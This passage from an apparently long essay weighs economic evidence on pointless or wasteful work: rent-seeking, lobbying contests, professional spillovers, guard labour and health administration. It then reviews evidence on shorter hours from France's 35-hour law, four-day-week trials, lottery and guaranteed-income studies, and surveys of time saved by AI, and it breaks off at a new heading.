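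Graeber also had a simpler reply to the market argument, which Reason's *Why Do So Many Modern Jobs Seem Pointless?* reports. He asked how employees who spend most of the day browsing the internet or making cat memes are secretly raising profits. The Economist's columnist accepts that firms waste a good deal of labour but rejects Graeber's explanation of why. A factory manager can count what each worker makes, but a service firm's output is hard to measure, so executives may know that half their staff's time is wasted without knowing which half. They respond with targets and meetings, which take up still more time. The column cites the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini, who count nearly 24 million corporate "bureaucrats" in America, one for every 4.7 workers, and think that moving them to more productive work could add $3 trillion to the economy.

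### Jobs that pay the employer and not society

The market defence also does not rule out jobs like that of a lobbyist who wins a subsidy at everyone else's expense, because these jobs are well worth their wages to the employer. Economists call such efforts to capture existing wealth rent-seeking.

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has inventive and ambitious people, and that what they do depends on "the rules of the game", meaning which activities bring wealth and standing. In ancient Rome, a respectable man could get rich from land, moneylending or political office, while commerce and industry were left largely to freed slaves. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of the time, made 2.2 million sesterces from his term in Cilicia, more than three times the yearly income he once said was enough for a life of luxury. Roman writers also told of a man who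 invented unbreakable glass and took it to the emperor Tiberius, hoping for a reward. Tiberius feared that the glass would make gold worthless and had him beheaded. Baumol uses these cases as illustrations and admits that they are not conclusive proof.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, explain why rent-seeking attracts the most able people. Talent pays best where people can apply a small advantage on a large scale. A surgeon can operate for only so many hours a day, but a slightly quicker trader can use that advantage on very large sums. Murphy and colleagues think most of a trader's gains come from less astute people on the other side of the deal, though they accept that trading brings prices closer to what assets are worth.

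In their account, rent-seeking does harm by using up labour, by taking so much from producers that they produce less, and by drawing away people who would otherwise have improved technology. Only the first is wasted work in the sense of hours people could simply stop working. The other two keep productivity lower than it could be, so everyone else has to work longer to produce the same things.

Murphy and colleagues tested the idea on 91 countries, using the share of college students enrolled in law as a stand-in for rent-seeking and the share in engineering as a stand-in for productive enterprise. Income per head grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster between 1970 and 1985 in countries where the engineering share was ten percentage points higher. It grew about 0.3 points slower where the law share was ten points higher, but this result was not statistically significant. It became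 significant only in 55 countries with larger student populations, and only after allowing for investment, schooling, government spending and coups. Countries that train many engineers also tend to do other things that help growth. The paper's conclusion that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth" is much firmer than this evidence justifies.

### Contests that cancel out

Rent-seeking wastes the most labour when rivals do it against each other. Suppose two drinks firms compete for $4 million of profit a year by hiring lobbyists, who cost $100,000 each. Each firm's share of the profit equals its share of the lobbyists. The table shows what one firm keeps after paying its lobbyists.

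| | Rival hires five | Rival hires ten |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hires five | $1.50 million | $0.83 million |
| Firm hires ten | $1.67 million | $1.00 million |

Whatever the rival does, a firm earns more with ten lobbyists than with five. Both therefore hire ten, split the market evenly and keep $1 million each. With five each they would also have split it evenly, and would have kept $1.5 million. They stop at ten because of what one more lobbyist brings in, which is about

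4b/(a + b)² million dollars

where a is the number of the firm's own lobbyists and b the number of its rival's. At ten each, this comes to $100,000, exactly what a lobbyist costs.

Each of the twenty lobbyists is worth their pay to the firm that employs them. If one firm dismissed five of its lobbyists while its rival kept all of its own, it would save $500,000 but lose about $667,000 of profit to the rival. Customers can't discourage the waste by buying from a leaner firm, because both firms have the same lobbying costs. The same is true of advertising that only wins customers from a rival, though real advertising also informs people about products, and lobbyists sometimes tell legislators something useful.

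Rising productivity does not shorten this kind of work. If better software let every lobbyist do twice as much, the shares would not change, and each firm would still want ten. By contrast, a farm tool that doubled output per hour would halve the labour needed to grow the same food. An essay on the "zero-sum economy" at Naked Capitalism (2018) suggests that slow productivity growth may come partly from the jobs that displaced workers move into. It treats Graeber's emphasis on demotivated people as a distraction. The lobbyists illustrate this, since any of them might love the job even though the work is zero-sum.

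Education may be partly a contest too. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, employers can't see how able applicants are, so they prefer those with more schooling, which able people find easier to get. If fifty jobs go to the best qualified of a hundred applicants, and everyone then studies for another year, the same fifty get the jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the value of schooling comes from signalling rather than skill. Bryan Caplan estimates that signalling accounts for about 80 per cent.

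### The value of whole professions

Some professions do other people far more good than their pay reflects, and others do harm. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) used other economists' estimates of these spillovers to study how income tax might steer talented people into more useful careers. They added each profession's spillovers to its income to get its value to society. The table gives their figures for the United States in 2005, with a last column calculated by their method.

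| Profession | Share of workers | Share of all income | Spillover, as a share of all income | Value to society per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.1% | 1.8% | +16.7% | $10.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | 3.2% | +7.3% | $3.28 |
| Engineering | 2.0% | 3.9% | +0.6% | $1.15 |
| Management | 3.9% | 12.9% | 0 | $1.00 |
| Management, less favourable estimate | 3.9% | 12.9% | −7.7% | $0.40 |
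| Law | 0.4% | 2.1% | −0.2% | $0.90 |
| Finance | 0.9% | 4.3% | −1.4% | $0.67 |

The finance figure comes from the extra fees that investors pay to fund managers who try to beat the market. One investor's gain is another's loss, so these investors can't beat the market as a group, and Lockwood and colleagues count all the extra fees as waste. They add that share and bond prices predict companies' earnings no better than they did in 1960, although the finance industry is now much larger. But prices might predict earnings worse if nobody tried to beat the market, so some of that effort is probably useful.

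The other figures are less reliable. The one for law comes from the regression by Murphy and colleagues, whose result for lawyers was weak. The research figure is the value people put on the longer lives that medical research has given them, and other methods produce 5.4 or 2.7 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017) reports that the main figure rose to 20.5 per cent in a later draft, and warns against taking any of these estimates literally.

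Lockwood and colleagues estimated teaching's spillover by taking the 10.5 per cent that an extra year of school adds to earnings and subtracting the 3.2 per cent of income that teachers earn. This assumes that people with more schooling earn more because they produce more. If a third of the gain instead came from signalling ability to employers, the spillover would fall from 7.3 to 3.8 per cent, and at Caplan's figure of 80 per cent it would be −1.1 per cent. Yet teachers are among the workers least likely to call their own work useless.

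Many of the zeros are assumptions. Where Lockwood and colleagues found no clear estimate, they assumed that people who gain or lose from a profession's work would bargain with those who do it until no spillover remained. They did this for doctors, sales staff, estate agents and artists, and for the 82 per cent of workers outside the eleven skilled professions, including every cleaner and driver. According to Marginal Revolution's *Taxation and the distorted allocation of talent* (2014), an earlier draft didn't estimate the spillovers but tried out left-wing and right-wing assumptions about which professions do harm.

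Even at face value, the figures give Graeber only limited support. Finance and law add less than they earn, as he would expect, but each dollar earned still adds 67 cents in finance and 90 cents in law. A job that was pointless in his sense would add nothing. Finance is also a small employer. If a third of its income (1.4 of 4.3 per cent) and a third of its hours are waste, stopping that work would save an average of about seven minutes in a 40-hour week. Including the clerks, programmers and cleaners whom the extra fees also pay for might raise the saving to about half an hour.

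### Guards and supervisors

Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev have counted what they call guard labour, work that protects property and enforces rules instead of making things. They put it at 5.2 million Americans in 2011, or about 3.4 per cent of the labour force, as quoted by (Roughly) Daily. The count includes police, private security guards, soldiers, prison and court officials, and people who make weapons. Private guards alone numbered over a million, as many as high-school teachers. The share of American workers in guard labour has risen fivefold since 1890, according to an article by Bowles and Jayadev quoted by the Santa Fe Institute.

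Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, use a much wider definition that includes occupations devoted to getting work out of other people. By that definition, guard labour rose from 19.5 per cent of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017. It was more common in local areas with higher inequality and weaker unions. They also found that having more supervisors lowered the pay of the workers they supervised.

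Hiring a supervisor can let a firm pay lower wages without producing more. Suppose slacking is worth $20 a week to a worker, but she has to take her next best job if the boss catches her. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, her current job must pay $200 a week more than the next best one to make working hard worthwhile. If a supervisor doubles that chance, $100 is enough. A firm with ten workers then saves $1,000 a week in wages, so a supervisor who costs $800 a week leaves it $200 better off with the same output.

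In other workplaces a supervisor might train people, settle disputes and stop work that would otherwise go wrong. An Econlib writer points out that supervisors are the largest group in Bowles and Jayadev's wider count, and that the economic historian Douglass North thought such people added value because they make property rights and contracts work. North estimated that about half of American output consisted of processing transactions. Both sides agree that many people check, record and enforce, but they disagree about whether complex production could do without them. Occupational counts can't settle this, and neither can a link between supervision and inequality, since unequal places may need more supervision for other reasons.

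### Administration in health care

Health care allows a better comparison, because countries treat similar illnesses under different rules. David Himmelstein, Terry Campbell and Steffie Woolhandler estimated that administration took about 34 per cent of health spending in the United States in 2017 and 17 per cent in Canada. Each Canadian province has one public insurer for most hospital and doctors' bills. American hospitals bill many insurers with different rules, and both hospitals and insurers employ people to argue over claims, much as lobbyists compete with each other.

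Health care took about 18 per cent of American national income, so the extra 17 points of health spending that go on administration come to about 3 per cent of national income. If that money pays for labour at average wages, it amounts to 1.2 hours of a 40-hour week. Some of the extra administration may provide things Americans want, such as a choice of insurer, and removing it would mean changing how the country pays for care. The studies behind McElroy and O'Neill's 30 per cent cut in health spending find more waste, but they also count other kinds, such as treatment that does patients no good.

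### Adding the estimates together

The next table turns the estimates into hours, assuming that everything each one counts is waste and that labour costs the same throughout.

| What the estimate counts | Size | Hours in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done by finance and law (Lockwood and colleagues) | 1.6% of income | 0.6 |
| American health administration above Canada's share | About 3% of income | 1.2 |
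| Managers' pay above what they add (Lockwood and colleagues, less favourable estimate) | 7.7% of income | 3.1 |
| Corporate "bureaucrats" (Hamel and Zanini) | Roughly a fifth of workers | 8 |
| Guard labour, including supervisors (Petach and Wilson) | 29.4% of workers | 11.8 |

The five rows can't meaningfully be added together, because a supervisor in a hospital billing office could appear in four of them. Their sum would take almost 25 hours off the week and leave about fifteen, the figure Keynes predicted.

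The row for managers' pay rests on a study by Thomas Piketty and colleagues suggesting that chief executives use bargaining power to take money from shareholders, so it doesn't measure labour. An overpaid executive may do useful work all day, and paying that person less would free no hours. The figure is also arbitrary. Management's spillover was zero under one theory and strongly negative under another, so 80,000 Hours averaged the two and got a loss of $64,800 per manager.

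Jobs that are part useful and part wasteful are harder still to measure. Murphy and colleagues admit that they exaggerate the distinction between productive work and rent-seeking, since few activities are purely one or the other. A court that enforces contracts makes trade possible, but it also hears suits that only move money between rich firms. Nobody could cut the court's work and be sure of cutting only the wasteful part.

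Two of the rows, the fees for trying to beat the market and the extra cost of American health administration, are close to measurements of effort that cancels out. Together they come to a little under two hours a week, and parts of both probably do some good. There is no usable figure for advertising, lobbying, most litigation or signalling. Lockwood and colleagues put sales and advertising at zero because in theory the effect could be good or bad, and they knew of no overall estimate. Two hours is therefore a guess at the part economists can measure, for the United States only, and the total could be several times larger.

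### How much, and whether it is growing

Economists who study rent-seeking agree with Graeber that a job can be profitable, well paid and skilled and still be worth less to society than it costs. IREF, in defending the market, denies this only where competition works, and competition does not stop the two drinks firms from hiring lobbyists. Graeber and the economists disagree about scale. He thought around half of all work was pointless or served pointless work, while economists who have tried to measure spillovers find large ones mainly in professions that employ few people.

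They also disagree about whether wasted work is growing. Finance is the best evidence for Graeber's view that it is. It makes up 8 per cent of the American economy, compared with less than 3 per cent in 1950, according to The Week's *Does your job create real value?*. Lockwood and colleagues cite figures showing that the part of finance that includes traders and fund managers grew from 0.35 per cent of workers in 1980 to 0.87 per cent in 2005, while its pay rose from about the same as other people's to more than three and a half times as much. Among men who left Harvard around 1970, more than twice as many went into academic careers as into finance. Among those who left twenty years later, one and a half times as many went into finance as into academia. If share prices are no more informative than they were in 1960, much of that growth was probably waste. But it added few working hours, since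 half a per cent of workers is equivalent to about twelve minutes of everyone's 40-hour week. The larger loss is the work those graduates would have done instead.

The rise in guard labour involves far more people. If its share had stayed at the 1950 level, about a tenth of American workers would be doing something else, or everyone could work four hours less a week. This rise counts as growing waste only if the extra supervisors add nothing, and Google's engineers, at least, came to doubt that. Workers' own answers show no sign of growing waste since 1989.

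## Trials of shorter weeks and of income without work

Cutting people's hours and seeing how much output falls is a more direct test of how much work could stop than surveying workers or counting lobbyists and supervisors. Governments have cut hours by law, and some firms have done so as an experiment. Researchers have also studied people who received money without working for it, to find out whether those who can afford more free time take it.

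### France's 35-hour week

In 1998 the French government announced that the standard working week would fall from 39 hours to 35, with no cut in monthly pay. Firms with at least 20 workers had to comply in 2000 and smaller ones in 2002. Firms that signed agreements to cut hours could claim payroll tax relief aimed at low wages. Longer weeks remained legal, but employers had to pay a 25 per cent premium for hours above 35. Managers and senior professionals mostly got extra days off instead of shorter weeks.

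*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two deadlines to estimate the law's effect. It compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997, which had to switch in 2000, with firms that had 10 to 18. The data cover roughly 14,600 firms from 1994 to 2001. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, any difference that opened between them after the first deadline is the effect of the law. Total hours in the larger firms fell by 6 per cent relative to the smaller firms, while value added (sales minus bought-in goods and services) fell by only 1 per cent.

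Value added per hour therefore rose by about 5 per cent (0.99 ÷ 0.94), but Carry and colleagues put the gain in productivity at 2 per cent. Most of the difference comes from machinery and skills. The firms kept their machines and buildings while using fewer hours, so each remaining hour had more equipment behind it. A common assumption is that a 1 per cent cut in hours lowers output by 0.7 per cent when the equipment stays the same. On that assumption, 6 per cent fewer hours should have cut output by a little over 4 per cent. It fell by 1 per cent, which leaves a gain of about 3.4 per cent to explain. The paper's figure after this step is 3.5 per cent.

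The firms also ended up with more managers and professionals and fewer other employees, so the average hour of work was more skilled. The researchers correct for this. They also treat the number of employees and the length of the week as separate inputs, so that the last hour of a long week can add less output than earlier hours. After these adjustments, total factor productivity, the efficiency with which a firm turns all its inputs into output, rose by 2 per cent.

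The 2 per cent figure measures whether firms got better at what they do. The plainer figures show how much a country gives up by working less, and in those a 6 per cent cut in hours reduced output by 1 per cent. If people produce little in the last hours of the week because they are tired, that is a good reason to drop those hours, even though the economists are right not to count this as an improvement in efficiency.

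The 2 per cent may also have required more effort from workers, as when an employee does 36 hours' work in 35. The surveys that Carry and colleagues examined suggest that reorganisation and more intense work were likely causes, and *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* describes workers as accepting more flexible and intensive work in return for more leisure.

These figures are averages over the larger firms, including those that would have cut hours without the law and those that had not yet cut them. The deadline raised the share of firms on a 35-hour week by about 35 percentage points. In firms that switched because of it, total hours fell by about 16 per cent and value added by about 3 per cent, so value added per hour rose by roughly 16 per cent. Their average week shrank by 5.7 hours, more than the four the law required. *Cornell study finds France's shorter workweek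 had unequal effects on workers* (2026) attributes this partly to shorter schedules spreading to some people who already worked less than 39 hours.

### Whether shorter hours create jobs

The French government's main aim was to reduce unemployment by sharing out the work. A hundred people working 39 hours a week do 3,900 hours in total, and at 35 hours each it takes about 111 people to do the same. But this reasoning assumes that the firm still wants 3,900 hours after hourly pay rises by 11.4 per cent, as it must if monthly pay stays the same.

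The number of jobs did not change. Carry and colleagues examined whether neither part of the reform had an effect or the two effects cancelled out. They used differences between firms, since those with mostly full-time staff had more hours to cut and those with many low-paid staff could claim more tax relief. Firms with many full-timers and little relief lost about 4 per cent of their jobs. From these differences, they estimate that the larger firms as a whole would have lost 3.8 per cent of their jobs without tax relief.

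| Change in the larger firms | With tax relief, as happened | Without tax relief, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | None | −3.8% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added | −1% | −1.6% |
| Value added per hour | about +5% | about +9% |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows why output per hour is a poor measure of a policy's success. Output per hour rises most in the case where more people lose their jobs, partly because most of the lost jobs are lower-skilled.

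Even with the relief, employment rose among managers and professionals and fell among everyone else. About 70 per cent of the lost output came out of the wage bill for lower-skilled workers, and the rest came out of profits. The relief covered about 60 per cent of the rise in hourly pay, and each job it saved cost the state 63 per cent of a year's gross wage, before counting any savings on unemployment benefit. The French evidence is therefore against the claim that shorter hours create jobs, and it was public money that prevented losses.

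Supporters of shorter weeks often promise both new jobs and higher productivity, but the more productivity rises, the fewer extra workers employers need. If people do in 35 hours what they used to do in 39, their employer doesn't need to hire anyone extra. If they get less done, the employer needs more staff but has to pay each of them more per hour.

Earlier reforms fit the French result. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed* that France's 1982 cut in the working week from 40 hours to 39 eliminated between 2 and 4 per cent of the affected jobs. Minimum-wage workers were affected most, because firms could not lower their monthly pay. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, found that Portugal's 1996 cut from 44 hours to 40 reduced employment and output at affected firms, which hired fewer people. Batut,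 Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, compared industries across five European reforms between 1995 and 2007. Hours fell and hourly pay rose, but employment did not increase. Value added per hour seems to have risen, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

The OECD makes one exception, for employers with enough power over local wages to pay workers less than they add to output. These employers can absorb a higher hourly cost without cutting jobs. In other cases, the OECD advises governments to offset the cost or to design the change so that it raises productivity.

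None of this is evidence against shorter hours as a way of taking wealth as time. People in France worked noticeably less and produced almost as much, but not all of them wanted the exchange on those terms. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá, in *Are the French Happy with the 35-Hour Workweek?* (2006), found that the law led more people to take second jobs and some to move to small firms, where the old hours still applied. In a French survey reported by Eurofound, 42 per cent of women managers thought their working conditions were improving and 19 per cent thought they were getting worse. Among unskilled women, 21 per cent saw the changes as positive and 31 per cent as negative. If people work long hours to keep up with each other, as Bowles and Park theorize, a general cut should be popular, and the French cut was popular among those who could arrange their own time.

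### Recent working-time laws

Several countries have since cut the legal week, according to the list in Carry and colleagues.

| Country | Year | Change in the standard week |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2018 | 43 to 42 hours |
| Colombia | 2021 | 48 to 42 |
| Chile | 2023 | 45 to 40 |
| Mexico | 2026 | 48 to 40 |

All four kept pay the same and none came with payroll-tax relief, so the right-hand column of the French results is probably the better comparison. That column may still be too pessimistic, since the last hours of a 48-hour week are likely to produce less than those of a 39-hour week. A proposed cut in Spain, which included no measure to offset employers' costs, failed in 2025, and one in Brazil was still pending in July 2026.

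### Four-day weeks

Most of the recent publicity has gone to firms that cut hours voluntarily. The largest study, Fan, Schor and colleagues' *Work time reduction via a four-day week finds improvements in workers' well-being* (2025), followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand for six months. Dolan's *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (2025) describes the trial in detail. The firms agreed to give people full pay for 80 per cent of their usual hours. Before starting, they redesigned their work and cut low-value tasks, such as unnecessary meetings. The researchers surveyed employees before the trial and at the end of it, along with 285 employees at 12 firms that kept their normal week.

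Working 80 per cent of a 40-hour week would mean eight hours off, but the average employee cut about five. Some cut eight or more and others between one and four. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, while the comparison firms saw no change. People who cut their hours most improved most. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, the researchers had wondered whether squeezing the same work into less time would make people more stressed, but stress fell. Better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of being able to do the job accounted for much of the improvement. The improvement was still there after twelve months, which makes it less likely that people were only responding to novelty or to being observed.

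This is decent evidence that employees at these firms felt better, but much weaker evidence that firms can maintain output with shorter hours, because the paper did not measure output. Its closest measure to productivity was "work ability", which employees rated themselves. Fan told Dolan that revenue, resignations and sick days had improved at the companies, but that nobody had yet adjusted for seasons or wider economic trends.

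The design has other weaknesses, most of which Fan acknowledges. The firms volunteered, so they probably expected a shorter week to work. The 12 comparison firms had been interested in joining but didn't, and some of their reasons may have affected how their staff felt. All 12 were American and many were non-profits or social services, according to New Atlas. Most of the employees were women with degrees who worked in offices, so the results provide little evidence about warehouse work. Employees who hoped to keep the shorter week also had a reason to give positive answers.

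Firms in the trial also reorganised work when they cut hours, and a worker freed from pointless meetings might feel better even on the old hours. Anna Kuokkanen, who reviewed the research for a Finnish union confederation, thinks the two changes belong together. She concluded that cutting hours mechanically doesn't necessarily work, according to the Helsinki Times. An employer choosing a policy may care only about the combined effect. But if dropping meetings was what freed up the five hours, the trial is better evidence that these firms had wasted time to cut than that people in general produce as much in less time. Firms with a lot of wasted time would also be the most likely to volunteer.

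Antti Kauhanen of Etla, a Finnish economic research institute, made the sharpest criticism in July 2025, ten days before the study by Fan and colleagues appeared. In Etla's *Nelipäiväinen työviikko?* ("A four-day week?"), he reviewed the reports on shorter hours in Iceland and Britain that had reached the Finnish press. He looked for a comparison group, preferably chosen at random, clear measures of productivity and wellbeing, and a comparison of both groups before and after, but found none of these. He also pointed out that organisations campaigning for a four-day week had produced the reports. Without a comparison group, he wrote, a change in the economy could explain the results.

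Stronge, Burchell and Frayne (2025) replied for the researchers in *Critics of shorter working week trials consistently miss the mark*. They pointed to pilots in Portugal, Germany and North America that did have comparison firms. They called randomised trials impractical because no two firms are alike, and because giving only some of a firm's staff Fridays off would create resentment and muddle the results. Many trials had instead compared each firm with its own past. As evidence on productivity, they cited revenue and, in Iceland, figures such as the number of invoices that Reykjavík's accounts department processed.

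Kauhanen seems to have been too harsh on the evidence from Iceland. The review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* lists a comparison group of 354 there, alongside 2,500 workers who went from 40 hours to 35 or 36, though the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. He was right about the British trial of 61 companies, which had no comparison group. The reply's argument about random trials is also weak. Differences between firms are the reason to assign them at random, since with enough firms the differences average out. Fan describes the real difficulty, which is that few companies will let their working hours be decided at random. She suggests that governments could pay them to take part.

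Etla returned to the subject in June 2026, calculating that producing in four days what now takes five requires 25 per cent more output per day. It found no evidence in productivity research for an increase of that size. The closest test is the French firms that switched because of the law. They cut hours by 16 per cent, so they needed about 19 per cent more output per hour to keep output unchanged, and they achieved about 16 per cent. That is closer than Etla's argument suggests, but the firms also had tax relief, and their workforce was more skilled at the end than at the beginning.

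About nine in ten firms in the 141-organisation study kept the shorter week. Safeguard Global, a workforce-management company with about 1,000 remote employees in 78 countries, tried a four-day week in 2023 to help it recruit and keep staff, but later dropped it. According to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek bred burnout and secret Friday work* (2026), some employees burned out working longer from Monday to Thursday to earn their Friday off. Others secretly worked on Fridays, and some who took the day off felt they were falling behind. The company now lets people choose their own hours and judges them on results. Its employees still had the same work to do during the trial, and Richard Freeman's account of colleagues competing for promotion explains why it can be hard to take a shared day off when colleagues are working.

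### Lottery winners

Shorter weeks with full pay raise hourly pay and restrict hours at the same time, so trials of them don't show what people would choose if they simply had more money. Lottery wins provide better evidence of that. A prize makes the winner richer without changing what an hour of work pays, so any fall in work is a pure income effect. Chance also decides who wins, which largely avoids the problem of comparing different sorts of people.

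*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared people in a large sample of Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning in the same draw. Many were savers whose bank accounts paid out prizes. Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, at once and for years afterwards, so a prize of a million kronor, then about $140,000, reduced earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year. The response was similar for men and women and across education levels, and winners reduced their earnings more than their spouses did. The researchers calculated that, over a lifetime, each extra krona of unearned income reduces earnings by 0.17 kronor for someone who wins at 20 and by 0.04 for someone who wins at 60.

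*Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) found something similar in a survey of about 500 people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. Big winners received their prize in yearly instalments over twenty years. Each extra dollar of prize money a year reduced earnings by about 11 cents, and by more among people aged 55 to 65.

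Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) found a far larger effect in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*. They used tax records to compare tens of thousands of American lottery winners with people who won later. For each extra dollar of unearned income a year, households earned about 50 cents less. Better-off households cut their earnings more than poorer ones.

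Part of the gap between these studies probably comes from how they convert a lump sum into a yearly income. Suppose a $100,000 prize leads someone to earn $1,500 a year less. If the prize counts as $5,000 a year, earnings fall by 30 cents for each extra dollar. If it counts as $3,000 a year, they fall by 50 cents. The right conversion depends on how quickly winners mean to spend the money, which nobody observes directly. The Massachusetts study avoids the problem because its winners were paid in yearly instalments, but there were few of them, and many of the people the researchers contacted did not answer.

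### Regular payments

Trials of guaranteed income make monthly payments to people chosen at random. OpenResearch, a non-profit group that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the largest American trial. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. All were between 21 and 40 when they joined. The larger payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 per cent.

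In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about the same amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,500 lower. A later version of the paper puts the drop in income at about $2,000 and the cut in work at one to two hours a week. Most of the freed time went to leisure. The researchers also looked at whether the money would let people hold out for better jobs, but found that the jobs did not improve.

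In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, compared them with 1,580 people who received no such payments. All of them lived alone, were aged 21 to 40 at the start and had take-home incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. DIW Berlin reported in 2025 that recipients had not withdrawn from work and that both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average.

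The German trial was too small to reliably detect a fall of 1.3 hours a week, the effect found in the American trial. If working weeks typically vary by ten hours from person to person, chance alone would often produce a gap of one or even nearly two hours between groups of these sizes. So the two trials don't contradict each other, even though people quote one as proof that basic income makes people work less and the other as proof that it doesn't.

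The table puts the results on one scale by applying each study's estimate to the same worker as before, who earns $800 for a 40-hour week and starts to receive another $800 a week that she doesn't have to work for. The last column assumes that her hourly pay stays the same and that each extra dollar has the same effect as the one before, which is doubtful for a sum this large.

| Evidence | Money | Fall in earnings per extra dollar | Her week becomes |
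|---|---|---|---|
| DIW Berlin | €1,200 a month for three years | None found | 40 hours |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Prizes, mostly lump sums | 4 to 17 cents, depending on age | 33 to 38 hours |
| Imbens and colleagues | Yearly instalments for twenty years | 11 cents | about 36 hours |
| Vivalt and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years | 13 to 18 cents | 33 to 35 hours |
| Logarithmic tastes (theory) | Permanent income | 38 cents | about 25 hours |
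| Golosov and colleagues | Prizes, converted to yearly income | 50 cents | 20 hours |

All the studies find that most people keep working when they can afford to work less, and all but the German one find that people reduce their hours. She would need $1,000 a week of unearned income to cut her work to Keynes's fifteen hours on the largest estimate, and about $4,500 on the Massachusetts one. If the smaller estimates are right, Keynes overestimated how much free time people want, even when they receive money without working for it.

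### What temporary payments to a few people cannot show

A permanent income could affect work much more than the American payments of $1,000 a month, which lasted only three years. Those payments came to $36,000, or about $86 a month if spread over the next 35 years, and somebody who planned that far ahead would hardly change her hours for that amount. She might also keep a job she wanted to leave, because when the payments stopped she would have to find another with a gap on her record. Some recipients were too poor to plan that way, though, and probably treated the $1,000 as ordinary monthly income. If so, their response is better evidence of how people would respond to a permanent payment. Lottery studies provide better evidence about long-term income, since a large prize can last for decades.

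Neither kind of study changes the world around the person who gets the money. Her friends still work on Fridays, and her employer still offers a full-time post or none, because it would not redesign its jobs for one person. If everyone received the money, free time might be worth more because other people would be free too, and employers might offer more short weeks. In the four-day-week study, employees of firms that had cut hours felt better even if their own hours had not fallen much, which hints at the first effect. Emulation could instead encourage longer hours. In Bowles and Park's model, households copy the spending of the rich. Paying one household does not change what the rich spend, but paying everyone, including the rich, would raise the standard that households try to match. These effects could be large, and researchers cannot tell from 1,000 scattered recipients which would be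 stronger.

Prices and wages would also change. A shop can find cover for one cashier who works less, but if every cashier in town did so, it would have to pay more, close earlier or buy machines, and the higher pay would draw some people back. If landlords raised rents because all their tenants had an extra $1,000 a month, people would feel less rich than the recipients in the trial did.

Participants in the income trials did not have to fund the payments they received. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. If the government raised that money by taxing wages, people would keep less from each hour of work, which would give them a further reason to work less that neither lottery winners nor trial recipients faced. A tax on land or on the profits of automated firms would not reduce what people earn from an hour's work. The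 lottery estimates are most likely to hold for a universal payment financed this way, because it would resemble a small lottery prize for everyone.

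## What workers do with the time AI saves

The French law and the four-day trials shortened the working week directly, and lottery prizes gave people the money to shorten it themselves. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or computer code on request, only makes some tasks quicker, and workers and employers then decide what to do with the time saved. A lawyer who drafts a contract in two hours instead of three could go home an hour early, start on another contract, check the draft for mistakes or read the news at her desk. Researchers have found many people taking on more work, some resting at their desks and very few going home early.

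### How much time AI saves

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of American workers about AI every quarter. By the workers' own estimates, AI saved 1.6 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In a 40-hour week, 2.2 per cent is about 53 minutes.

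That average covers everyone with a job. Only 39.2 per cent of them had used AI for work in the previous week, so each user saved about 5.6 per cent of the week, or two and a quarter hours, assuming that users work average hours. The same calculation for late 2024, when 28.2 per cent were users, gives 5.7 per cent. The total rose because more people were using AI, but the saving per user did not rise, although the models improved greatly in between. New users may save less than experienced ones and hold down the average per user, or people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

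European workers report larger savings. When economists at the European Central Bank surveyed people in 11 euro-area countries, the median AI user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7 per cent of working time (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). Since 48.8 per cent of workers both use AI and save time with it, the economists estimate the saving across all workers at about 3.8 per cent. Using the mean would probably give a higher figure, because a few people report very large savings. People who use AI to write or fix code say they save almost eight hours a week, but only about 8 per cent of workers use it for that.

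If people took the whole European saving as free time, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 38.5 hours. Ordinary productivity growth of 2 per cent a year would allow the same cut after two years.

### Hours in the Danish records

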